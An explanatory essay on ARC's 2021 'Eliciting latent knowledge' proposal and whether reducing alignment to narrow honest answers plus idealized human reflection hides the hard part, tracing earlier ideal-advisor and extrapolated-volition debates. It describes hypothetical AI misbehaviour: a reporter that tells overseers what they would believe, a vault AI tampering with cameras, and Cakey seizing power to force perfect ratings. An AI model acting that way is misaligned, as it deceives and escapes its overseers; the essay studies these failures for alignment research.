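# Does reducing AI alignment to narrow honest answers plus idealized human reflection hide the hard part?

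## The proposal and the charge against it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. One of its oldest problems is value specification, which means stating an AI's goal precisely enough that pursuing it hard gives outcomes people would endorse. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organization that Paul Christiano had founded earlier that year, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report on the seemingly different problem of how to get a trained model to tell people what it knows. In an appendix, the report suggests that honest answers to plain factual questions might be enough to give even a very powerful AI an acceptable goal. People could use those answers to direct the AI to keep them safe, and then work out the hard questions of value in their own time.

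In this report, "the reduction" is the claim that honest answers to narrow questions, plus a procedure for deferring to people's later reflection, are enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI. Critics suspect that relying on words such as "safe" and "human" brings back everything that makes values hard to specify. Defenders answer that people can check case by case whether these words apply, without a theory of value.

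### Why a goal is hard to state

The best-known illustration predates modern AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies, by any physically possible route. The owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the owner's elderly mother is inside. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner gives it a photograph of her and a rule that the farther she gets from the center of the building, the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The device also has a regret button and steers away from any future in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam crushes the owner before they can press it.

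Each new rule prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the owner also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things that no rule covers. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a May 2024 note, he explained that this claim concerns how much information a goal has to contain and does not address how well a machine could understand or predict human values. A superintelligence might know perfectly well that nobody wanted the explosion and still have a goal that allows it. ARC's proposal addresses this gap between knowing and wanting. It assumes a model with extensive knowledge and is an attempt to turn that knowledge into a goal.

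Adding more rules does not close the gap. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about today's general-purpose models, whose possible uses and outputs nobody could list in full.

In machine learning, developers specify what they want through a score used to reward the system during training. Outer alignment means having a training objective that would be good if the AI maximized it. Christiano and his co-authors illustrate a failure with Cakey, an AI that bakes cakes and receives a rating from 1 to 10 for each. The ratings measure the quality of ordinary cakes reasonably well, but maximizing them leads to disaster. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake a 10 forever.

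The argument over the reduction is about outer alignment. Inner alignment is a separate worry, because a system can score well in training while pursuing a different aim, then act on that aim after deployment. ARC's researchers wrote that their plan would not remove this danger even if people carried it out perfectly.

### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report the information it has about the world, not what a human observer would believe. The ELK report's running example is the SmartVault, an AI-operated building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge samples of the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches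 for action sequences whose predicted footage looks good.

Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake. Another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Both look perfect on screen. Yet the predictor must in some sense have the missing information, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show after the tampering. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may get past any set of sensors. They also disliked the idea of forever adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

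They would prefer to ask, so they attach a second component, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal work to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on easy situations, where they are certain of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in the hard ones.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. To show why, the report treats both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's network has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack." The direct translator, which is the reporter ARC wants, finds the diamond among the points in space and sets the human's variable to match. The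 human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

In the easy training cases, the person watching is always right, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same score. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a plan that would fool the person watching, which is the case people built the reporter for. If the human labelers ever make a mistake, training even favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

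ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Much of its 2021 report presents training methods that might favor the direct translator, each followed by a counterexample. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in the worst case. The distinction between direct translators and human simulators has outlasted those methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper about training language models under varying strengths of oversight, still uses it to introduce ELK. The argument over the reduction is about what one could do with a solution if ARC had one.

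### Which questions count as narrow

ARC deliberately limited the solution it hoped for to honest answers to what it calls "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Narrow elicitation is ELK limited to such questions, which humans already understand. ARC's researchers count an answer as a failure only if it is clear that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer, and knew better. If a thief has carried off the diamond and left a replica, "Is the diamond still in the room?" is clearly a straightforward question.

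Narrow elicitation leaves out a good deal. If an AI knows that viruses cause flu while its overseers blame miasma, a kind of bad air, it does not have to teach them about germs. It may also attribute to chance anything for which they have no concepts. Ambitious elicitation would also cover unfamiliar concepts, borderline cases and hidden influences on human judgment. Christiano and colleagues thought their methods probably could not achieve this.

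This rules out the obvious way to use an honest model, which is to ask it how good the consequences of an action would be and then train an AI to take the actions that get the best answers. That question is far too broad. Judging a distant future might involve deciding whether some alien form of life has moral value, and people today may lack the concepts to understand the answer, let alone check it.

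### A chain of delegates

ARC's way around this is a form of indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal by what people would conclude after a specified process of reflection rather than by a list of values. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity* gives a typical version, in which the standard is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano worked out a more formal scheme in 2012. ARC's 2021 version stays closer to ordinary life and proceeds roughly a day at a time.

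Suppose an AI, M, is considering several actions, each leading to a different possible world. M's user could hand the next decision to a person in one of those worlds. The natural choice is usually the user's own slightly older self, whom people tend to trust. A user who is about to die, or who knows someone wiser, might choose another person.

Suppose H1 is the user in a possible tomorrow where M has locked the door, and H′1 is the user in one where M has left it unlocked. Today's user asks M narrow questions about what happened to each of them over the 24 hours and learns that H1 got fed while H′1 missed a meal, which is a reason to pick H1. This is a local judgment about what happens to a person over a short period. The user does not try to calculate how a locked door will affect the world in fifty years.

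H1 then chooses the next delegate, H2. Because H1 does not exist yet, M has to predict whom H1 would pick from the same set of possible worlds, with the same chance to ask M questions. H2 picks H3, H3 picks H4, and this continues for a long time until it reaches a final delegate, whom the report calls Hlimit. M then chooses its action by predicting how much Hlimit would like it.

The entire chain takes place in M's predictions, before M acts. Today's user never has to evaluate the far future. If each person in the chain has good reason to trust the next, people somewhere along it will have learned enough to evaluate that future, and the user adopts their verdict. M doesn't need to foresee the verdict in detail. It can keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf, and wait to use that influence until they have made up their minds. The proposal's argument that M could manage this rests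 on a comparison with an unaligned AI. To gain power, such an AI would have to reason about future copies of itself handing resources to still later copies, so an equally capable M should be able to reason about a sequence of people.

The footnotes add details to the sketch. A "favorite" delegate is the person whose decisions the user most trusts, but it might be better to choose a spread of candidates, because the top candidate may be unusually likely to choose badly. AI assistants could debate which candidate should get the job and settle their factual disagreements by questioning M. A firm or a group of friends could also follow the same procedure in place of a single user.

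Other complications are more fundamental. Because the real world involves chance, each step would select a probability distribution over people. It would choose the distribution with the highest expected score from a random member of the previous one. Combining the scores of people who disagree is not straightforward, though ARC's researchers believed the problem was solvable. A delegate might also discover that M has no way to get any food tonight and wish M had acted differently last week. Such complaints should influence what M does now, so the chain has to run backward as well as forward. M must also answer conditional questions, such as what the user would say next week if M did one thing today and another thing later. The report leaves open whether it is reasonable to expect this of a model.

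### Four assumptions and a warning

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that they consider critical if the chain is to be a reasonable thing for an AI to optimize:

1. Keeping humans safe and relatively happy is fairly easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
2. People are content with a future in which AI systems mostly wait for humans to figure out what is good, and in the meantime do the basics by current moral standards. Doing those basics does not get in the way of acquiring resources.
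3. The AI can do basic reasoning about what humans want and what future humans will say.
4. The humans taking part are basically reasonable and reason correctly about their situation, at least at the level of the report's own arguments.

The assumptions about easy safety and patient waiting together restate what Christiano elsewhere calls strategy-stealing, the idea that an aligned AI could gain influence for people in any way that an unaligned AI could gain it for itself. The list's demands on the AI look modest for a system as capable as M, but its demands on the humans are greater than they sound, because every delegate down the chain has to meet them, including people who have lived for years in circumstances that M arranged.

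Christiano and colleagues wrote that the definition is "not intended to be fully precise or to necessarily be desirable." They offered it to show why narrow elicitation might be enough, and hoped to return to the subject in later articles. They thought there was "a good chance" that narrow elicitation suffices for deploying powerful AI safely. They also said most readers should care about the narrow problem for a simpler reason, which is that it is the sensible place to start even if a harder version turns out to be necessary. Refuting the delegation chain would therefore leave most of the report intact.

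It would still be a loss for ARC's researchers, because their larger plan uses the chain. To replace Cakey, they would first search for instructions that let a human with AI assistance bake equally good cakes. ELK would translate whatever opaque model of the world those instructions relied on. The assisted human would then score predicted futures by a rule of thumb (keep humans safe, preserve options, defer to future humans), and developers would train a new AI on the scores. ARC's researchers judged that ELK contains much of the difficulty of this plan, and called it a good candidate for the subproblem "hiding all the 'real meat'" of alignment. Next to that remark, they listed what they were leaving out, including the complexity and incoherence of human values, the design of a philosophically competent reasoner, and the specification of counterfactuals. The scoring step appears to need all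 three.

### Three versions of the charge

The suspicion that the reduction hides the hard part can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most damaging charge, if it held, would be that the plan is circular because its key terms already contain the values they are meant to replace. The Alignment Forum's wiki calls a concept *value laden* when an agent could not reliably apply it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. For example, an AI might have to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably does not matter, but a 5% rise in serotonin that significantly changes the patient's emotional state does, and biology alone does not determine which changes are important. "Person" is also value laden. Programmers could train an AI on many clear examples of people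 and never think to include a cryonically suspended brain, which by many natural measures is more like a rock than a living human. Whether to protect it depends on what people care about and why.

The delegation chain depends on M's answers about whether tomorrow's user is safe and whether the user is still the one answering. If "safe" and "human" are value-laden, M needs a specification of human values to run the procedure that was supposed to produce one. The same problem arises when a person delegates to a machine, which the chain also allows. In the wiki's example of a simulated brain, a simulation is "good enough" if using it loses almost nothing that people value. But the wiki entry also contains a remedy. An AI could minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with its operator. It would not need to learn which side effects are important, because the category of all side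 effects has a simpler boundary than the category of important ones. A critic who argues that the plan is circular therefore has to find a case that this kind of caution cannot handle.

One can reject all of that and still make the conservation charge, which is that ARC moved the difficulty without reducing it. If Yudkowsky is right that a good goal contains a great deal of information, the information has to come from somewhere. In the chain it comes from people, which is a real gain because nobody has to write it down. But Hlimit's verdict is worth following only if H1, H2 and the rest lived, talked and changed their minds in ways that led to good judgment, and someone has to specify those ways. Wei Dai gave a reason to expect trouble here in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and human values may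 have the same weakness, so even an "aligned" AI might corrupt them by accident. The ARC report describes a related problem, subtle manipulation, in which influence changes someone's later conclusions without anything they would recognize as wrong.

The charge that the proposal moves the difficulty without reducing it is a claim about relative difficulty, so it is hard to settle with a single example. Defenders of ARC's proposal can agree that the problem has moved to human reflection but argue that it is easier there, or at least more familiar, since people without AI already have to wonder whether their own reflection leads anywhere good.

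The neglect charge is that nobody is doing the postponed work, and a critic can make it while accepting that postponing the question is fine in principle. Some of the evidence comes from ARC researcher Michael Winer. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), he calls the question of what to align an AI to "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda." He says that few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on it productively, and that tests are years away. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, back as ARC's executive director in 2026, describes its agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and address misalignment.

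Complaints that the hard part is neglected need sorting, because people disagree about what the hard part is. Nate Soares (2022) reviewed a range of research proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and judged that a central problem was neglected. The problem was that an AI's capabilities may suddenly generalize much further than its alignment, which is quite different from the question of whose reflection to trust. More researchers could fix neglect, but not the other versions of the charge, such as that the definition is circular.

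ARC replies that nobody has to define "safe" or "human" in general. The plan needs only local checks, one for each short link in the chain, such as whether a person ate, whether anyone is hurting them, and whether they look the same as yesterday because they are the same person or because someone replaced them with a double. On this view, such questions have plain answers in a world that is going well. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the AI should have steered toward a different world. A good plan therefore avoids borderline cases, so nobody has to rule on them. Winer, who thinks the subject is neglected, still finds this local picture more plausible than one in which a "committee of the thousand greatest minds" decides what is good.

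## Before 2021: defining values by reflection, and the first objections

Philosophers argued about a version of the reduction long before anyone applied it to AI. Several said that what is good for a person is whatever a better-informed version of that person would recommend. Their critics asked what counts as "better," which is close to the charge that ARC's plan is circular.

### The ideal advisor

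Several philosophers define a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would advise their ordinary self to pursue. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 explain why with two examples. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, desires something bad for them, so a person's good can't be whatever they desire. It also can't be whatever they would desire if they knew all the facts, because someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed person would already know them and have no desire to look them up.

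In Peter Railton's well-known 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt appealed to the desires that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis appealed to what people would want to want if they could imagine the options as fully as possible. Connie Rosati, a critic, called such views "ideal advisor" theories. Like ARC's delegation chain, they are attractive because they don't require a list of good things, since the person's own psychology supplies the content.

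The difficulty is describing the ideal conditions. Some descriptions contain value terms, such as John Harsanyi's 1982 version, which requires the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice." Somebody has to decide which state that is. A theorist can avoid such terms by requiring only complete information, but then the description fits many possible advisors and gives the person no reason to obey any one of them.

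David Sobel pressed this point in 1994 with four objections. One is that a fully informed person's outlook still changes over time, so the advisor of one year may contradict the advisor of the next. Picking a single moment would be arbitrary, and combining the advice requires a rule for weighing one outlook against another.

Two more objections concern how the advisor would experience different lives. Sobel held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgment of another. The most plausible advisor would therefore live every life in turn, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the advisor insane. A theorist could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but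 perhaps no version of the person who stayed sane through this would be similar enough to speak for them.

Sobel's remaining objection is that the advisor might recommend death, because someone used to a near-perfect existence could see an ordinary life the way most people would see their own life after severe brain damage.

David Velleman, writing about Brandt, objected that the same facts affect people differently depending on how they picture them, so "vivid exposure to the facts" does not describe a single condition. Rosati doubted that a person has reason to accept the verdict of someone whose outlook may be so unlike their own. A theorist can address these problems by requiring an advisor who pictures the facts in the right way and judges ordinary lives fairly, but "right" and "fairly" are value terms, so the definition becomes circular again.

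The best reply separates defining a person's good from finding out about it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method of finding out only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Muehlhauser and crazy88 illustrate this with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another. This combines many voices without requiring anyone to live every life and forget it. Sobel's worry about contempt for ordinary lives may still apply, and someone has to choose the members carefully, since a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad." But even if the parliament is a poor definition of a person's good, it could still teach people something about what they value.

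Even a good definition can be somewhat vague. A definition of "heap of sand" would be suspicious if it gave a sharp answer for every number of grains. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles in a theory can be.

How much this reply helps ARC depends on how an AI uses the result. If people can inspect a parliament's advice and reject it, modest errors may not matter much. But ARC proposed its chain as something for an AI to optimize, and a powerful optimizer may find the cases where the verdict is wrong, as the Outcome Pump did with its owner's rules.

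### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI developer also needs a definition that a machine can use. A comment under the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88 explains this with chess. A philosophy student advises a programmer to make the program play "good moves," meaning wise and well-informed ones, but the programmer can't implement that advice. A rule for checking whether a board position is a win would help, because the program could then search for moves that lead to a win. Even if a perfect search is far too slow, the programmer knows what to approximate. The comment presents ideal-advisor theories as attractive for AI because they seem to offer a similar procedure, in which the developer gives a model of the person more knowledge, runs it for longer, and reads off the result.

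The best-known early proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but his "volition," as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to get box B. Anyone can work out what Fred would want when the mistake is this simple. It is much harder to say what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want a powerful AI to do. The AI would need a procedure for deriving Fred's volition from a model of his mind.

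Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together." It would then act where those wishes agreed. He also wanted the AI to notice when this process was failing. He called unpredictability in the result "spread," self-contradiction "muddle," and the difficulty of explaining the result to people as they are today "distance." If spread and muddle grew too large, the AI would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

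Most of the proposal's unfinished work is in the procedure itself. Yudkowsky joked that a process could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and be given the same name. A more realistic problem arises when Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to outgrow it, but hatred is his real motive. Yudkowsky would exclude the murder from Fred's volition, and few people would disagree. But to exclude it, the procedure has to favor Fred's hopes about himself over his hatred, and nothing in Fred's brain is labeled as the part that should win. The procedure must also choose which social influences to include. Yudkowsky suggested that it might leave out the most appealing trash-talk television.

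He answered that the first version only has to be good enough to determine what procedure people would prefer, and then replace itself with that one. But he acknowledged that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Programmers choose the starting point, and he left open whether different reasonable starting points would lead to the same final procedure or to several, each acceptable by its own standards.

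Even in 2004, Yudkowsky thought that choosing an AI's goal was easier than designing an AI that would keep a chosen goal without wiping out humanity, though he thought failure at either stage could be fatal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry, recommends the idea only to developers who trust their ability to align an AI with a complicated target.

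### The 2012 formalization

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace the vague procedure with a precise one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay about this and related proposals, describes how the construction places a model of a single person's brain in a fully specified environment and lets the person reflect for centuries. The person's final output is U, the quantity the AI tries to maximize. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the definition only has to specify exactly what it would produce. The AI can reason about the answer, much as a chess program can approximate perfect play.

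Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible," meaning that pursuing it without any caveats would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The "not terrible" standard is far lower than Railton's, and a goal can meet it without specifying what is good.

The construction also shows that a program can specify a brain and a room in full detail, and output a definite number, without settling whether that number deserves deference. That depends on whose brain it is, what is in the room, and whether centuries of reflection there make a person wiser or just stranger. ARC's 2021 chain avoids the imaginary centuries, partly because a real AI might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition.

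### Wiser selves and the critical core

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an essay on why people need a theory of human values. In the discussion under it, he argued that indirect normativity can fail in ways we can already describe. The reflecting humans might choose a "siren world," which looks wonderful to anyone assessing it but is terrible underneath. Their society might develop harmful pressures, or the ideal environment might twist them in some unforeseen way. Designers can take precautions against these failures but can't guarantee success.

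Armstrong thought this showed that "human values" cannot mean the outcome of reflection. If it did, the outcome would be correct by definition, and worrying that reflection might go wrong would make no sense. A theory of values would offer a standard for checking the result, and perhaps a way to automate the check.

A reader replied that the idealized humans could worry about the same failures. They could develop their own theory, quarantine parts of the process, and examine those parts from outside. Any failure that people can foresee, and could fix once they noticed it, should then disappear. Armstrong called this "the almost fully general counterargument" because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He thought the argument had some use, but he didn't want to rely on it. He had come up with some of these problems himself, and other people, even idealized ones, might never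 think of them, or might do so only after altering themselves. Including many different people could catch more problems, but a larger group has more complicated social dynamics, which somebody has to design for ahead of time.

Another objection was that Armstrong had not explained why the present is a better time to solve these problems. He answered that people understand the pressures on themselves now much better than those on simulated future selves, and agree more with their own current values than with whatever those selves might come to value. He therefore wanted to solve value problems early and leave technical ones for later. He thought the outcome would be tragic if later versions of people became very powerful and held harmful values.

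The most useful reply was that participants do need to know some critical set of considerations before they start, but can work out the rest from there, so they don't need a complete theory of value. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of values would be a direct way to supply some of those considerations.

Given that agreement, much of the remaining disagreement is about how large the core must be. The reduction saves a great deal of work if the core is small, such as a warning not to alter oneself before others have checked the plan. It saves much less if the core must include an account of which changes of mind are improvements. The exchange did not produce a list of what the core must contain. The claim that wiser people will handle a problem also depends on the assumption that the process makes people wiser, so it cannot support that assumption.

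### Why behavior does not reveal values

One could try to avoid reflection by having an AI infer what people want from what they do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function (a score for each possible action in each situation) that would explain the observed behavior. Because people make mistakes, the AI also has to work out how their wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough to separate what people want from how they act on it.

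Armstrong and Mindermann use three objects to describe a person. The policy, π, is what the person does in every situation. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot help.

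For every planner p, they define a reversed planner, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). If one gives the reversed planner the reversed reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A person who wants R and pursues it with ordinary human competence behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite of R and fails in a perfectly systematic way. Several stranger explanations fit the same behavior just as well.

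| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary human planner, p | R | Wants R and makes the usual mistakes |
| The reversed planner, −p | −R | Wants the opposite of R and reliably fails to get it |
| A planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
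| A planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does the worst thing available |

In most sciences, researchers prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) only requires two minus signs, which take very little code in any reasonable programming language. The sensible explanation and its reversal are therefore about equally simple.

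The last three explanations in the table are among the simplest. Given any pair that fits the behavior, a program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. It then needs only a few more lines to build any of those three pairs, so no other explanation can be much shorter. A programming language could give the correct explanation a one-character name, but its designer would already need to know which explanation is correct.

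Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is probably more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. For example, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changes what people are willing to pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but they do prove that the minus signs cancel, which is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

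The missing piece is an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. People make such assumptions constantly, and often agree about when someone has acted against their own interests, so they must share many of them. But what counts as a mistake can be unclear even to people. The essay *Ethics is not geometry* gives the example of lottery winners and people who become paralyzed, whose extreme happiness or depression is only temporary. One could call this a bias in how people react to their circumstances, or a means of getting what they want.

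Coherent extrapolated volition depends on drawing this boundary. To find out what Fred would want if he knew more, an AI has to correct his errors without changing his values, so it has to be able to tell them apart. ARC's chain is less exposed to this problem because it does not infer a reward function from the user's behavior, and the delegates can correct their own mistakes as they go. The theorem also does not apply to methods that look inside a mind.

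An appendix to the paper explains why looking inside an agent's head might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confidence that he probably will. These goals are opposites, but either one explains the call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. They would still need to know that the part labeled "cards" represents cards. This is much like the translation problem that ELK is supposed to solve, so the theorem gives ARC a reason to want ELK as well as a reason for caution.

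The caution comes from another appendix, about manipulation. Suppose a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann model this with an AI that can either leave a person alone or change their behavior so that they pursue a new goal perfectly. Afterwards, the person may be rational with different values, or their values may be the same and the AI has overridden them. Both explanations predict the same behavior. In the model, an AI that serves an imperfectly rational person also has an incentive to take control, because it can make them pursue their original goal perfectly. In a footnote, they concede that the formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination."

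The same ambiguity arises in a delegation chain whenever a later delegate disagrees with an earlier one, because the later person may have corrected an error or lost something important. Honest answers about what happened to the delegates would help, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The theorem does not establish how many assumptions that takes. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a minimal set, with enough data, would suffice.

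### Which ideal self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), published in the same year as the ELK report, examined the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. This view had been his own best guess about ethics. He compared humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its code. Programmers could make Clippy smarter and check that the slot hasn't changed. Humans have no such slot, and the idealization is supposed to produce their values from a tangle of beliefs, habits and conflicting desires, so nobody can test it by checking that the values stayed the same.

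Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world, which is probably not conscious, contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He cannot explain its appeal to ordinary Joe, who would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He may see something precious that Joe cannot, or his values may have become alien to Joe's. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would flag this case but would not settle which is true. A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may consider it brainwashing before reading it but will consider it insight afterward.

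Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealization:

- One could specify it without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But the order in which someone learns things may affect where they end up, and information alone does not settle how to weigh one intrinsic value against another.
- One could use the procedure that the person now endorses. But people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and this approach leaves no room for them to be wrong about it.
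- One could use the procedure that the person's idealized self would endorse. This is circular, and many procedures would approve of themselves. A person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of Joe think about a question for a thousand years, he can always ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why nobody is supervising them.

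Carlsmith also gives the case for tolerance. Most reasonable procedures may converge, and those that don't may still agree on a lot. Hardly any plausible ideal version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be mistakes even if the ideal selves disagree about everything else. He thinks these ideal selves can serve as advisors, but none has final authority. People have to choose whom to trust, and he thinks they partly create themselves by choosing.

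In a reply under the essay, someone who had sketched an idealization procedure in a 2012 post, evidently Christiano, agrees that idealization "doesn't really work as a definition" of goodness. He still considers it a useful heuristic for people who are busy preventing a catastrophe or competing with one another. They could take "little baby steps," with each version of themselves approving the next. Carlsmith found this a reasonable process to defer to, and it closely resembles the chain that ARC published.

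The same reply admits that even apparently simple steps are value-laden, because a person has conflicting desires and different processes could favor different desires. In a group, early decisions about how to reflect can change the balance of power. The method also becomes much less useful after a few steps, once people have fixed the most urgent and obvious problems and have to choose among idealizations that all seem reasonable.

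## December 2021: the argument that "safe" and "human" need only local checks

The argument for checking the delegation chain one short link at a time starts by assuming that, in a world that is going well, it is never ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy. Christiano and colleagues add that people need to know the causal history of what they see on camera, meaning the events that explain why the scene looks as it does, but don't have to classify the scene itself.

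### Why the people on camera look safe

Suppose a powerful AI has been running for some time, and the cameras show people who look safe and seem to be living as they want. The natural explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. Other histories would produce the same footage:

- The pictures may come from somewhere other than the camera.
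- The camera's light sensors may have failed.
- The camera may be pointing at a moving picture of a person.
- The figures on screen may be automata in human shape.
- They may be actors playing happy people.
- They may be the original people, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

In each of these histories, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it so. A moving picture could show anything, and it shows people going about their business because its maker made sure it did. Computers in a person's neurons could likewise produce a much wider range of behavior than the person ever showed.

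Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the AI why the person on camera looks like the person who was there yesterday. The usual explanation is that they are the same person, and people don't change much in a day. If someone kidnapped the original person and put a doppelganger in her place, they look alike because the kidnapper chose a good match. The AI need not describe the kidnapping, which may have involved technology unknown today, and it may even attribute the resemblance to chance. But it must not give the usual explanation when it is false.

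There is some reason to expect the AI to know the difference. To predict the footage after the kidnapping, it has to take the doppelganger into account, because a badly chosen double would have looked different. ARC's researchers treat a feature of a model's computation as strong evidence of knowledge if it tracks a fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so. A definition of "human" may not improve predictions, since an AI could predict every pixel without determining what counts as a person. There might then be no stored answer to elicit.

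The same approach works for objects. Someone sits on a chair at 7:05 and asks at 7:06 whether it is still the same chair. The AI may model the world only as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. It should still answer yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair looks as it did. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair has been there all along.

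Now suppose someone replaced the chair during that minute, one tiny piece at a time. People could argue about whether it is still the same chair, as philosophers have about the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced until none of the originals remain. But "nothing has happened to it" would still be false. The ship keeps its appearance because people choose new planks that resemble the old ones. Christiano and colleagues care more about which explanation of the ship's appearance is true than about whether it is the same ship, and the question about the explanation has a clear answer even when the one about identity does not.

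### Random numbers, bad air and strawberries

One of the report's examples concerns how much of a person such a check can cover. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Tiny machines in his brain have altered the electrical field in a neuron and tipped him toward that answer. ARC's researchers would still let the AI call it random, because people can't explain such a choice any further and don't understand the chemistry of neurons well enough to recognize the machines' influence as unusual.

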